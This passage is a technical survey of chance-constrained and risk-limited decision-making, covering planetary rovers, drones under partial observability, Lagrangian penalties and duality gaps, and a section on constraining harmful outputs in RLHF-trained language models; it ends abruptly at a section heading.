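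Shen and colleagues show that, under some continuity assumptions, a deterministic policy is enough when Δ = 0, but a positive Δ may require a random choice between two actions, like the rover's choice between boulders and gravel. When Δ = 0, every action in the mixture must be free of risk, so the agent loses nothing by always taking the best one.

### Harmful answers from language models

The choice between these limits now matters in training language models. A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the corresponding MDP, the state is the user's prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The transitions are deterministic because each action only adds a token to the text. The randomness comes from the prompts that users send and the model's random choice of tokens.

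Developers commonly train these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the developers train the language model to score highly on it. In 2023 Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which separates helpfulness from harm. People make the two comparisons separately, and a second model, the cost model, learns to score harm. The language model then maximises its average reward subject to

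E[ C(x, y) ] ≤ 0,

where x is a prompt, y is the model's response, and a cost above 0 means that the response is harmful. Ideally, every response would have a cost of at most 0. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that this is hard to achieve with neural networks, because it covers every possible response, so Safe RLHF and many later methods limit the average instead.

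Costs in Safe RLHF can be negative, so Markov's inequality doesn't apply. If 99 responses have a cost of 1 and one has a cost of −99, the average is 0 and the constraint holds, although 99% of the responses are harmful. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation" and gives an example in which a response with a cost of −10 offsets one with a cost of 5.

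Peng and colleagues found the same effect in a trained model. Its average cost was already below the threshold, so further training under the average limit didn't make it safer, even though nearly half of its responses were harmful. They replace each cost C with max(C, 0), so that a very safe response counts as 0 and can't offset a harmful one. The average of these rectified costs is 0 only if the model never gives a harmful response, which makes their target an almost-sure constraint. During training, the algorithm subtracts the rectified costs from the reward with a weight that grows, up to a cap, while violations continue.

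They compared this method with Safe RLHF on two small open models, using test prompts from a public safety dataset. The percentages are the share of responses that the cost model rated safe:

| Model | Training | Average cost | Responses rated safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Before safety training | 6.24 | 43.99% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% |
| Alpaca-7B | Rectified costs | −13.85 | 96.08% |
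| Llama3.2-3B | Before safety training | 7.51 | 41.59% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Rectified costs | −12.43 | 91.46% |

Under Safe RLHF, the Llama model comfortably satisfied the average limit, yet the cost model still rated 23% of its responses harmful. Rectified costs reduced this to under 9%, still well above the target of zero. The same cost model also guided the training, which may make these results look better than they are. GPT-4 judged responses too, mostly to other prompts. It rated 68.60% of the Llama model's responses safe after training with rectified costs, compared with 45.91% under Safe RLHF. For the Alpaca model, the figures were 72.03% and 51.16%. Rectified costs did better in both evaluations, although a much smaller share of the Llama model's responses was rated safe with GPT-4 and its prompts.

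Other researchers defend the limit on the average. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that enforcing safety on each response requires a worst-case constraint over all possible responses, which leads to "brittle" optimisation. Like Peng and colleagues, it uses a rectified penalty, but it averages the costs before rectifying. With costs of −10 and 5, the average is −2.5 and the penalty is zero. Peng and colleagues rectify first, which gives costs of 0 and 5 and an average violation of 2.5. Their algorithm averages violations rather than searching for the worst response, so the objection applies more to a literal worst-case limit than to their method. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also limits the average cost, when choosing among responses from a finished model.

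### Tail limits for language models

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) criticises Safe RLHF for giving no guarantee about the worst outcomes, and compares the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. Its constraint, first-order stochastic dominance, requires the trained model's cost to exceed each threshold no more often than the reference model's does. This amounts to a chance constraint at every threshold, with each Δ taken from the reference model. The probabilities refer to the harm scores of responses, but the standard is relative. If the reference model gives harmful answers in 30% of cases, the trained model may give them equally often.

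RLHF research has mainly used CVaR as an objective. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes maximising the average reward over the worst fraction of a model's possible responses to each prompt. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) used this approach to make text less toxic and reported better results than standard RLHF, with slightly less fluent text by one statistical measure. It relies on a single reward model, so the designer doesn't set a separate limit on harm. Sampling is also inefficient, because a simple method has to discard every response outside the chosen tail, as *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out. To learn from the worst 1%, it would discard 99 responses out of 100.

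### High confidence in an average

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, keep the limit on the average but add a guarantee about the training procedure:

Pr( E[C(x, y)] ≤ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where τ is the permitted average cost. The probability on the left is over the data that the procedure happens to receive. With δ = 0.1, at most one in ten repetitions of the procedure with fresh data should return a model whose average cost is above τ. This is a statement about confidence in an average, and the fraction of harmful responses could still be large.

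Their method sets aside part of the data for a safety test and trains a candidate model on the rest, using a pessimistic version of the limit. It then scores the candidate's responses to the reserved prompts and calculates an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If the bound is too high, it returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model, and the developer can fall back on an earlier one. The guarantee assumes that the average of the test scores is approximately normally distributed, and that users send the same kinds of prompts after deployment as in the data. An attacker who rephrases harmful requests would violate the second assumption.

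Chittepu and colleagues repeated the procedure 30 times with a small model, using resampled training sets of 1,000 prompts and δ = 0.1. All 30 models met the limit. If the trials were independent, this would rule out a failure rate above about 9.5% with 95% confidence, which only just supports the promised 10%. In a second experiment they ran each method once at each of five thresholds from 0 down to −12, which is too few runs to establish a failure rate. Their method met all five thresholds, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12.

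The meaning of the threshold is also uncertain. Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model only on comparisons of which response is more harmful, and the training loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' costs. Adding 10 to every cost would leave the loss unchanged, so the comparisons don't determine which cost separates harmless responses from harmful ones. Peng and colleagues train their cost model on labels that mark individual responses as safe or unsafe, in addition to comparisons, which ties a cost of 0 to a human judgement.

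### Almost-sure limits on each response

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, apply a limit to every response without retraining the language model. Their system, InferenceGuard, adds up the harm cost of a response as the model writes it and requires the discounted total to stay within a budget. They assume that costs are never negative, so safe passages can't offset harmful ones. They add the remaining budget to the state, as in the wear-budget construction, and assign an infinite cost to running out. They prove that if the best policy has a finite average cost in this enlarged problem, it stays within the budget with probability 1. This condition requires that some policy can avoid running out with certainty, since any chance of running out makes the average cost infinite. A language model can presumably meet it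 more easily than the rover, because it can usually decline to answer.

The working system only approximates this policy. It samples several continuations, keeps the ones that score best, and repeats until the response is complete. A small neural network predicts whether an unfinished response will stay within budget, and a large finite penalty replaces the infinite one. If every sampled continuation is harmful, the system has no safe one to choose.

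Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard on prompts from the same family of safety datasets, with a budget of 10 for each response's total cost, as scored by a learned cost model. With Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, 91.04% of responses stayed within budget, compared with 100% for Beaver-7B-v3, which had already been safety-trained. The 9% of violations with Alpaca show that the theorem's guarantee doesn't carry over to the working system. Even with no violations in 3,400 independent responses, the size of the full test set, the true violation rate could still be almost 0.1%. When Ji and colleagues added a penalty on harm to competing methods, those methods achieved reasonable average costs but still went over budget on some responses, much as expected from Peng and colleagues' objection. Ji and colleagues leave deliberate attempts to bypass a model's safety training to future work.

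### A chance constraint on safety regressions

Entesari and Fazlyab come closest to a chance constraint in the ordinary sense, but their 5% limit isn't a limit on harmful answers. They address a problem that arises when a developer trains a safe model further on a new task, which can undo its earlier safety training. They take 5,000 prompts with known safe responses and measure how much less likely the model becomes to give each one. Their constraint is

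fraction of examples whose loss rises by more than 0.1 ≤ 5%,

where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the safe response. A rise of 0.1 means that this probability falls by about 10%. The fraction therefore refers to a fixed set of examples and to deterioration relative to the starting model.

Gradient-based training needs a smooth measure of violations, so Entesari and Fazlyab replace the count with an upper bound. In their main experiments, the bound simplifies to ten times the rise in loss, or 0 if the loss falls. The algorithm therefore keeps the average rise, with falls counted as 0, below 0.005, which is the Markov limit Δ·d = 0.05 × 0.1. This limit is strict, but it works here because improvements on some examples can't offset deterioration on others, as they could in a plain average. But training estimates the bound from small random batches, so violations can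 sometimes exceed even the 5% limit.

They tested the method on three language models by mixing equal numbers of harmful examples and ordinary task examples into the training data. A separate classifier then judged the models' responses to 700 harmful prompts. For Qwen-3.5-4B on a film review classification task, it flagged 35.0% of responses as harmful before the new training, 54.6% after training without the constraint and 34.0% after training with it. Accuracy on the task was 97.3% without the constraint and 95.7% with it. On school mathematics, the constraint kept harmful responses at 36.0%, compared with 63.7% without it, but reduced accuracy much more, from 63.3% to 26.7%.

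With Llama-3.1-8B on the film-review task, the classifier flagged 77.6% of responses as harmful even under the constraint. The starting model's rate was 78.6%, and the constraint limits only deterioration, so it doesn't require improvement. The main comparison included seven other defences, but none was the same algorithm with a plain average limit, so the experiments don't show how much of the benefit came from the form of the constraint. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest scoring the model's own responses in future work, which would make the constraint closer to a limit on harmful answers.

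## Hidden states, and whether the limit holds along the way

A drone with a poor position fix can enter and leave restricted airspace without detecting it, and the run still counts as a failure. To limit the failure probability of such an agent, the designer has to use its belief to calculate the risk at the start and to decide how much risk the agent may still take after further observations.

Rodrigues Quemel e Assis Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, modelled this problem as a chance-constrained POMDP (CC-POMDP). It consists of a POMDP, a failure set F of hidden states, a finite horizon and a risk bound Δ. The agent maximises its expected return subject to

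Pr( sₜ ∈ F for at least one t up to the horizon | b₀, π ) ≤ Δ,

where b₀ is its belief at the start. The constraint refers to hidden states, but the policy can respond only to past actions and observations.

The model also covers limits on a running total. Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues (2018), in *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives*, limit the probability that the discounted return falls below a threshold. They show how to turn this problem into a CC-POMDP by adding the time and the total so far to each state, much as the rover's state included its remaining wear budget. They also warn that the best deterministic policy can have an arbitrarily lower return than the best randomised one.

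### Execution risk from a belief

When the agent can see its state, its execution risk is the risk of failing now, plus the probability of surviving times the average later risk. *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path* (2023) proves this by separating the runs that fail in the current state from the runs that don't. The proof can drop the condition that the agent has survived because the agent knows its state, so survival adds no information about where it will go next. When the state is hidden, survival does add information, because it rules out every state in F and makes the other states more likely.

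Rodrigues Quemel e Assis Santana and colleagues therefore had to derive execution risk again for beliefs. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, restate the result for continuous states. With a finite number of states, it starts from the immediate risk, which is the probability that the agent is in a failure state now:

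r(b) = Σ b(s), over all s in F.

The other runs, a fraction 1 − r(b), are safe so far. To describe where the agent is in those runs, the planner sets the probability of every failure state to zero and rescales the rest:

b⁺(s) = b(s) / (1 − r(b)) for s outside F, and 0 for s in F.

From this safe belief, the usual prediction and Bayesian update give the probability of each observation o after an action a, and the belief b′ₒ that follows it. The execution risk is then

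ER(b) = r(b) + (1 − r(b)) × Σₒ Pr(o | b⁺, a) ER(b′ₒ),

with ER(b) = r(b) at the horizon. The action a is the one that the policy takes after what the agent has actually observed. It can't depend on whether the agent has failed, because the agent may not know.

Suppose a drone's belief assigns probability 0.2 to already being in restricted airspace. If it is still outside, its next and last move takes it inside with probability 0.1. Its execution risk is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. The calculation needs b⁺ because the 0.1 applies only if the drone is still safe.

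Using the ordinary belief instead can overstate or understate the risk. If a drone that is inside stays inside, the ordinary belief after the move assigns 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 to being inside. Replacing 0.1 with that figure gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.424, which is too high because it counts the runs that had already failed twice. If a drone that is inside always leaves on the next move, the ordinary belief assigns only 0.08 to being inside, and the result is 0.264. This is too low because the belief averages the runs that were still safe with runs that had failed and then left the airspace. A planner with a limit of 27% would accept this policy even though 28% of runs fail.

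The ordinary belief also gives the wrong probabilities for observations when calculating execution risk. Suppose the drone detects a radio beacon only inside restricted airspace, and a drone that enters stays there. It detects the beacon after its last move in 28% of all runs, but in only 10% of the runs that were safe before that move. The reward depends on all runs and the execution risk only on the safe ones, so Zhitnikov and Indelman point out that a planner would in principle need two separate trees of future observations. They build one and reweight it for the risk calculation. Here, each sampled future with the beacon would get a weight of 0.10/0.28 ≈ 0.36, and each one without it a weight of 0.90/0.72 = 1.25.

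None of this is necessary if a failure ends the run and the agent notices, since an agent that is still running then knows that it has survived. *Bi-directional Value Learning for Risk-aware Planning Under Uncertainty* (2019) uses a model of this kind, in which the failure set contains beliefs and reaching one of them stops the plan. The risk of a policy is

1 − E[ Πₖ ( 1 − p(F | bₖ, π(bₖ)) ) ],

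where p(F | bₖ, π(bₖ)) is the probability that the next action leads to failure. The survival probabilities multiply along each sequence of beliefs, and the formula then averages over the sequences. Even with simplifications like these, the number of sequences grows quickly with the horizon. ConstrainedZero's learned estimate of the failure probability avoids the need to go through them all.

### What averaging over observations allows

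Suppose a rover drives to the mouth of a gully, at no risk, and looks in. With probability 90% it sees that the way is clear, and there is no further risk. With probability 10% it sees that the way is blocked, and driving through then overturns it with probability 10%. Its execution risk at the start is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

The policy "drive through whatever you see" meets a limit of Δ = 1%, even though a rover that has just seen a blockage drives on with a 10% risk of overturning. Out of 1,000 rovers following this policy, about 100 will see a blockage, and about ten of those will overturn.

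A rover that always drives through has a 1% risk of failure whether its camera is on or off. Zhitnikov and Indelman show that when the sequence of actions is fixed in advance, the observations cancel out of the failure probability. Observations reduce the risk only if the policy responds to them, and a limit at the start does not require a response as long as the average risk is low enough.

Zhitnikov and Indelman consider this a serious defect. In their example, the agent receives one of three equally likely observations. After the first, it is safe with probability 0.1, and after either of the others, it is safe with probability 1. The average is 0.7, so the plan satisfies a requirement of 70% safety, even though the agent has a 90% chance of failing after the first observation.

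How bad this is depends on what else the agent could do. If the rover has no alternative once it reaches the gully, the designer accepted the 10% branch by accepting a mission with a 1% risk. Suppose instead that the rover can turn back safely, and that getting through the gully earns 100 while turning back earns 60. Driving through a blockage has an expected return of 0.9 × 100 = 90. At the start, the expected return is therefore 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 90 = 99 for a rover that always drives through, and 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 = 96 for one that turns back at a blockage. Under the limit at the start, the best policy is to drive through, which uses the permitted 1% risk where it earns the most.

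A limit at the start also makes the branches depend on each other, which Ayton and Williams identify as the main reason such problems are hard to solve. If the clear route carried a risk of 0.5%, it would use 0.45 of the permitted 1 percentage point, and the risk after seeing a blockage could be at most 0.55/0.1 = 5.5%. The rover at the blockage would then have to turn back because of a danger on the clear route, which it didn't find. This looks arbitrary if we consider only the rover's situation at the blockage, but it makes sense to a designer choosing a policy for the whole mission.

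### The same limit at every belief

The designer can instead require ER(b) ≤ Δ at every belief the agent may reach while it still has actions to choose. A deterministic rover then has to turn back at a blockage, which lowers its expected return from 99 to 96 and its overall risk from 1% to zero. A randomised policy could drive through one blockage in ten, with an expected return of 96.3 and an overall risk of 0.1%. Both policies take much less risk than the 1% the designer was willing to accept.

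If the rover can't turn back, no policy that approaches the gully satisfies this limit, so the rover has to stay away. If it has nowhere else to go, the problem has no solution, even though the mission met the limit at the start.

Descriptions of the CC-POMDP differ on where the limit applies. Chatterjee and colleagues define it with a single bound, Δ, on the probability of entering a failure state during the run. According to Zhitnikov and Indelman, the search algorithm RAO\* enforces the limit from every belief before the last. In the gully example the two versions give opposite answers, so a claim that a planner "satisfies a 1% chance constraint" is ambiguous unless its author says where the limit applies.

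The same Δ applies at every belief, although a belief near the start has many steps ahead and one near the end has few. Zhitnikov and Indelman note that nobody has settled how the limit should vary with depth. They also object that the constraint becomes harder to satisfy as the horizon grows, because the risk at each step has to be much smaller than Δ. For example, a total limit of 1% over ten equally dangerous steps leaves about 0.1% per step. This is a real drawback, but it follows from limiting the risk of the whole run.

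Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2022), in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study the same requirement for visible states and add a rule for states where no action satisfies it. In every state, the agent should take the best-performing action that is safe enough, or the least unsafe action if none is. This avoids infeasibility, but they found that a simple learning algorithm may never settle on a policy.

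Their example has two states between a failure on the left and a goal on the right. In the left-hand state, the agent chooses a direction and moves that way with probability 0.7, or the opposite way with probability 0.3. In the right-hand state it has no choice, and it reaches the goal with probability 0.3 or returns to the left-hand state with probability 0.7. Each move costs 1, so heading left pays better because it ends the run sooner. The limit on failure is 85%. The possible plans have these risks:

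- Always heading right fails in 58.8% of runs.
- Heading left once, and right on any later visit, fails in 82.4%.
- Always heading left fails in 88.6%.

An algorithm whose current policy is "right" tests "left" by assuming that the agent will go right afterwards. It finds a risk of 82.4%, which is within the limit, and switches to "left". The policy is now "always left", whose risk of 88.6% is over the limit, so the algorithm switches back, and the cycle repeats forever. This happens because the risk of going left depends on what the agent will do on its next visit, which the algorithm is still deciding. Lee and colleagues prevent the oscillation with recursive constraints, and offer an approximation that needs less computation and errs on the side of safety.

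Ayton and Williams, who also assume visible states, avoid the dependence between branches with a test that a planner can apply to each history separately. If every history that a policy can produce passes, the policy is guaranteed to satisfy the limit at the start. The test also rejects some policies that satisfy the limit. On problems small enough to find the true optimum for comparison, the average loss in reward was a few percent.

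### Limiting the share of unsafe futures

Zhitnikov and Indelman propose a constraint with two numbers. A sequence of future beliefs is safe if every belief in it assigns a probability of at most Δ to being in F at that moment. The constraint limits the share of sequences that are unsafe:

Pr( the sequence of beliefs is safe ) ≥ 1 − ε,

where the probability is over the observations the agent may receive. In their example with three observations, one sequence in three is unsafe at Δ = 0.3, so the constraint rejects the plan unless ε is at least a third. The test for each belief doesn't have to be a probability. For collisions, they also suggest limiting the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of how far the robot is from the safe region, so that a deep collision counts for more than a scrape.

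Whether the constraint accepts a plan depends on what the agent observes, even when the observation comes too late to affect the outcome. Suppose Δ = 1% and ε = 5%, and the rover that always drives through the gully gets no reading after a blocked crossing. Its belief then assigns a 10% probability to having overturned. This is over Δ, so every sequence with a blockage is unsafe. These sequences make up 10% of the total, which is over ε, so the constraint rejects the plan. If the rover instead has a tilt sensor that shows whether it has overturned, its belief after a blocked crossing assigns either 0 or 100% to failure. Only 1% of all sequences end with a belief of 100%, so the constraint accepts the plan, although the rover acts exactly as before and overturns equally often.

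Zhitnikov and Indelman set ε to 0 when they compare their constraint with a chance constraint. Doing so removes this particular reversal, because the plan is then unacceptable with or without the sensor. But if a sensor reveals every failure, setting ε to 0 requires a policy that never fails, and such a policy may not exist.

The constraint applies to each belief separately, so it doesn't tighten as the horizon grows, which Zhitnikov and Indelman count as an advantage. But as with a stage-wise limit, small risks can still add up to a large one over a long run.

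In return, the constraint is easier to compute. It uses the ordinary belief, so the planner needs only one set of observations for reward and safety. With ε = 0, the planner can discard an action as soon as one sampled belief is unsafe. In simulations, Zhitnikov and Indelman's planner was much faster than a chance-constrained planner and had about as many collisions. This supports the claim about speed more than any claim about safety. Sampling also weakens the guarantee. A planner that samples ten possible readings at the mouth of the gully has a 35% chance of drawing none that shows a blockage, and would then classify the plan as perfectly safe.

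### Counting the risk already taken

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) adds the cost the agent has already incurred to the cost it still expects to incur. The paper limits the expected cost of a run rather than its failure probability, but the same question arises about when the limit should apply.

In one example, a rover can go through tunnel A, which gives more reward but may be rocky, or tunnel B. Crossing rocks incurs a cost of 10 for wheel damage, and the expected cost must be at most 5. The rover starts with a belief of 0.5 that tunnel A is rocky. A sensor that is right 80% of the time then raises this to 0.8 or lowers it to 0.2, with equal probability. The expected cost of tunnel A is 8 after a "rocky" reading and 2 after a "not rocky" one, which average to 5. If the limit applies only at the start, the best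 policy is therefore to go through tunnel A whatever the reading. In half of all runs, the rover gets a "rocky" reading and still enters tunnel A at an expected cost of 8, although tunnel B has a lower one. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

They replace the limit at the start with a limit after every history:

expected cost so far + expected cost still to come ≤ limit.

After a "rocky" reading, tunnel A would bring the sum to 8, so the rover has to use tunnel B. "Expected cost so far" includes risks the agent has taken, whether or not any damage occurred. A policy can't use a coin toss to average a high-cost action with a low-cost one, because the next sum includes the full expected cost of whichever action it draws. Ho and colleagues prove that, if any policy satisfies all these limits, some deterministic policy is optimal.

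They compared the two kinds of limit on several test problems. In the cave, the highest possible reward is 12 under a limit at the start and 10 under the recursive limit. In RockSample, a standard test, a rover uses a noisy sensor to decide which rocks to sample. The table gives the average reward, with the share of runs that broke the recursive limit in brackets.

| Problem | Limit at the start | Limit at the start, replanning at each step | Recursive limit |
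|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 12.00 (51%) | 6.12 (0%) | 10.00 (0%) |
| Tunnels, a larger cave | 1.61 (50%) | 1.22 (31%) | 1.03 (0%) |
| RockSample (5,7) | 11.98 (41%) | 9.64 (18%) | 11.77 (0%) |
| RockSample (7,8) | 10.78 (36%) | 11.17 (20%) | 6.61 (0%) |

The percentages show how often policies like those in the first column rely on runs with a low expected cost to make up for others. Ho and colleagues conclude that this behaviour is built into the limit and isn't specific to the cave. The percentages don't mean that the policies broke the limit they were designed for, which applied only to the average at the start.

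The recursive limit reduced the reward by 2% in one version of RockSample and by 39% in the other, but some of the larger loss may come from the algorithm rather than the limit. When Ho and colleagues raised the cost limit on RockSample (5,7) until it had no effect, their algorithm reached a reward of 15.3 in 1,000 seconds, while the algorithm from the first column reached 24.0. Slow search could therefore explain some of the loss that appears to come from the constraint, especially on the larger problem.

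Replanning explains the low reward in the middle column for the cave. The planner first chooses tunnel A because its plan is to carry on even after a "rocky" reading, for an average reward of 12. When that reading arrives, it replans from its new belief, under which tunnel A has a cost of 8, and switches to tunnel B. Choosing tunnel B at the start would have earned 10. The planner kept track of the cost it had left, but its first plan relied on a later decision that it would not make. Under the recursive limit, it accounts for the later restriction from the start.

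### Fresh limits and remaining budgets

Many planners make a new plan after every step or stage, because they can't prepare for every observation in advance. If each plan gets its own 1% limit on the probability of failure, the probability for the whole run can be far higher than 1%. Suppose a mission has ten stages, and each new plan takes a 1% risk in the next stage and none afterwards. Every plan satisfies the limit when the planner makes it, but if the agent survives the stage, the next plan adds another 1% risk. Over all ten stages, the probability of failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

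To keep the original limit, the planner has to carry forward what remains of it. If the agent takes a risk r in one stage and a risk x over the rest of the run, its total risk is r + (1 − r)x. Requiring this to be at most Δ gives

x ≤ (Δ − r) / (1 − r).

If Δ = 1% and the first stage carried a 0.4% risk of failure, an agent that survives it has a limit of (0.01 − 0.004)/0.996, or about 0.60%, for the rest of the run. Spread evenly over nine more stages, that is about 0.07% each. The planner repeats the calculation after every stage, using the latest limit in place of Δ.

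Ho and colleagues' budget for expected costs works similarly, but it subtracts each action's expected cost without dividing by the probability of survival. The division makes little difference when risks are small, but it makes a large one in Lee and colleagues' example, where the limit is 85% and one attempt to go left carries a 70% risk. Subtraction alone would leave a budget of 15%, while the formula leaves a surviving agent with 0.15/0.30 = 50%. That is enough to go right on any later visit, at a risk of 41%, but not to go left again, at 58%. An agent that remembers its budget therefore goes left once and then right, and no longer oscillates.

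The formula gives an average over the observations that may follow, so the planner still has to divide the budget between them. In the gully, the drive to the entrance uses none of the 1%. Giving both branches 1% makes the rover turn back at a blockage. But the clear branch needs nothing, so a planner that wants the highest return can assign the whole budget to the blocked branch, which occurs one time in ten and can therefore carry 10%. Zhitnikov and Indelman give the corresponding formula from RAO\*, in which the most that one branch can risk immediately is

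( (Δ − r)/(1 − r) − the other branches' immediate risks, weighted by their probabilities ) / the branch's own probability.

Meeting this bound doesn't make an action safe, since the branches may carry further risks later. A planner that replans under a limit set at the start has to store how it divided the risk budget. If the rover reaches the blockage and looks up only the original 1% limit, it will abandon the plan it has been following.

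When a risk budget is carried forward, two rovers in the same place with the same belief can act differently because one of them took a risk an hour ago and the other didn't. Some designers may dislike this, since the danger ahead is identical and the past risk can no longer do any harm. The only reason to treat the rovers differently is that the original limit applied to the whole run, and over many missions, rovers that ignored their past risks would fail more often than it allows. A designer who cares only about the danger of each decision can set a limit per stage instead, and accept that the total risk will rise with the number of stages.

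A budget is also of little use if the planner doesn't look far enough ahead. Ayton and Williams note that planners with a short horizon can guarantee the risk bound over the steps they consider, but not that a safe enough action will exist afterwards. For example, a rover with a remaining risk budget of 0.60% might plan five steps and drive down into a crater at a risk of 0.1%. If every route out carries a risk of 2%, and the rover can't finish its mission at the bottom, it has kept within its budget so far but can't continue to do so. Preventing this requires an estimate of the risk beyond the planning horizon, which may itself require searching many states.

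## What a penalty in the reward can and cannot express

The rover that chose between boulders and gravel could be steered onto the gravel either way. A penalty weight λ above 9.9 did it, and so did a risk bound of 5%. With a third route, a penalty may no longer be able to do what the bound does. Suppose a rover has these three routes, with invented figures and no discounting:

| Route | Expected reward | Failure probability |
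|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.1% |
| B | 12 | 1% |
| C | 20 | 3% |

The designer sets Δ, the limit on the probability of failure, to 1%. Route C exceeds the limit and B earns more than A, so B is the best single route.

### A route that no penalty weight selects

With a penalty of λ for a failure, the routes are worth 10 − 0.001λ, 12 − 0.01λ and 20 − 0.03λ. The rover takes whichever is worth most:

| λ | A | B | C | Route taken |
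|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 | 20 | C |
| 200 | 9.8 | 10 | 14 | C |
| 300 | 9.7 | 9 | 11 | C |
| 400 | 9.6 | 8 | 8 | A |
| 1,000 | 9 | 2 | −10 | A |

The rover switches from C to A at λ ≈ 345 and never takes B, because B beats A only when λ is below 222 and beats C only when λ is above 400.

On a graph with failure probability on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis, each route is a point. For a given λ, all points with the same penalised value lie on a straight line with slope λ, and the rover takes the route that touches the highest such line. That route is always on the upper edge of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around all the points. At a failure probability of 1%, the line from A to C is at a reward of 13.1. B earns only 12, so it lies 1.1 below the line and no λ makes the rover take it. If B earned 14, it would lie above the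 line, and the rover would take it for any λ between 300 and 444.

The same holds for problems with thousands of policies. A designer who raises λ step by step finds only the policies on the upper edge of the hull, and sees the failure probability fall in jumps. If a jump goes from above the permitted risk to below it, the best policy within the limit may be one that the search skipped.

### Duality, the shadow price and the gap

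Lagrangian duality is the standard theory of replacing a constraint with a price. For each λ of 0 or more, define

q(λ) = max over π: [ J(π) − λ × ( risk(π) − Δ ) ].

This is the penalised problem plus a constant, λΔ, so the same policy is optimal. A policy that satisfies the limit has a risk of at most Δ, so the amount subtracted from its reward is zero or negative, and the value in the brackets is at least J(π). Therefore, for any λ, q(λ) is at least the best reward available under the limit, a result called weak duality. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimises q(λ), which gives the tightest of these upper bounds.

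For the three routes, the brackets contain 10 + 0.009λ for A, 12 for B and 20 − 0.02λ for C. The largest of these is q(λ), which reaches its minimum of 13.1 at λ ≈ 345, where A and C tie. The best single route that meets the failure limit earns 12, so the duality gap is 1.1. This gap equals B's distance below the line from A to C.

The minimising λ is the shadow price of the limit. Here it is 345 per unit of probability, so raising Δ from 1% to 1.1% raises the upper bound by about 0.345. If there were no gap, the rover would earn that much more. If it could choose only single routes, its reward would stay at 12 until Δ reached 3%, then jump to 20. In that case, the shadow price would mislead a designer who used it to decide whether to loosen the limit slightly.

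A similar jump occurred on real terrain when Ono and colleagues planned a Mars landing. They minimised the distance a rover would have to drive after landing to reach its science targets, so their λ was in metres. With Δ = 1%, they obtained λ = 725, a landing risk of 0.99% and an expected drive of 637.8 metres. With Δ = 0.1%, no λ gave a risk of 0.1%. At a λ of about 800, the best place to aim jumped from one science target to another with fewer obstacles around it, the risk fell to 0.016%, and the expected drive rose to 644.8 metres.

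The lander left 84% of its permitted risk unused but lost very little by doing so. By weak duality, the loss is at most λ times the unused risk, which here is 801 × 0.00084, or about 0.67 metres. The same bound is much less reassuring in the three-route problem. A planner that searches for λ by root-finding would settle on A, since C breaks the limit, and leave 0.9 percentage points of risk unused. The bound on its loss is 3.1, and it actually loses 2 compared with B, a sixth of the reward.

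Ono and colleagues' path-planning example, on a grid of 10,000 cells, resembled the Mars case more than the three routes. The planner used 87% of the allowed risk when the bound was 10%, 95% when it was 1% and 90% when it was 0.1%, and some of the shortfall came from the tolerance of the search. A large gap seems most likely when the agent has a few very different options, which is also when a designer can most easily compare them by hand.

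### When the rewards change

Suppose the designer of the three-route rover has set λ = 400, so the rover takes A. If the rewards then double to 20, 24 and 40 while λ stays the same, the penalised values become 19.6 for A, 20 for B and 28 for C. The rover switches to C, and its failure probability rises from 0.1% to 3%. With a 1% limit on the failure probability instead of a penalty, the rover takes B before and after the doubling, because doubling the rewards changes neither their order nor the failure probabilities.

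Whether the switch to C is a mistake depends on why the rewards doubled. If an engineer only changed the units, λ should have doubled too, and forgetting to double it has made the rover thirty times more likely to fail. If instead a new instrument has made every sample twice as valuable, and losing the rover is as bad as before, a designer who assigns a fixed penalty to failure should want to take more risk.

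The chance constraint has the opposite weakness. Under a 1% limit, the rover would refuse C even if C earned a million. It would also choose B over A if B earned only 10.01, accepting ten times as many failures for a gain of 0.01, because the constraint treats all risks within the limit alike. A designer who dislikes this can combine the limit with a penalty equal to the loss a failure causes. With λ = 100, the three routes are worth 9.9, 11 and 17 after the penalty. The 1% limit still rules out C, so the rover takes B. If B earned 10.01, it would be worth 9.01 after the penalty, and the rover would take A.

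Designers can also correct the penalty by searching for λ again after every change, as Askew did for reservoirs. With the doubled rewards, the switch from C to A happens at λ = 690 instead of 345. But the search needs a target failure probability, so the designer still has to choose Δ. According to Ono and colleagues, stakeholders in space missions usually want to specify this probability, and they call the penalty on a failure state "arbitrary". Whether people understand λ or Δ better is a separate question.

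### Tossing a coin between routes

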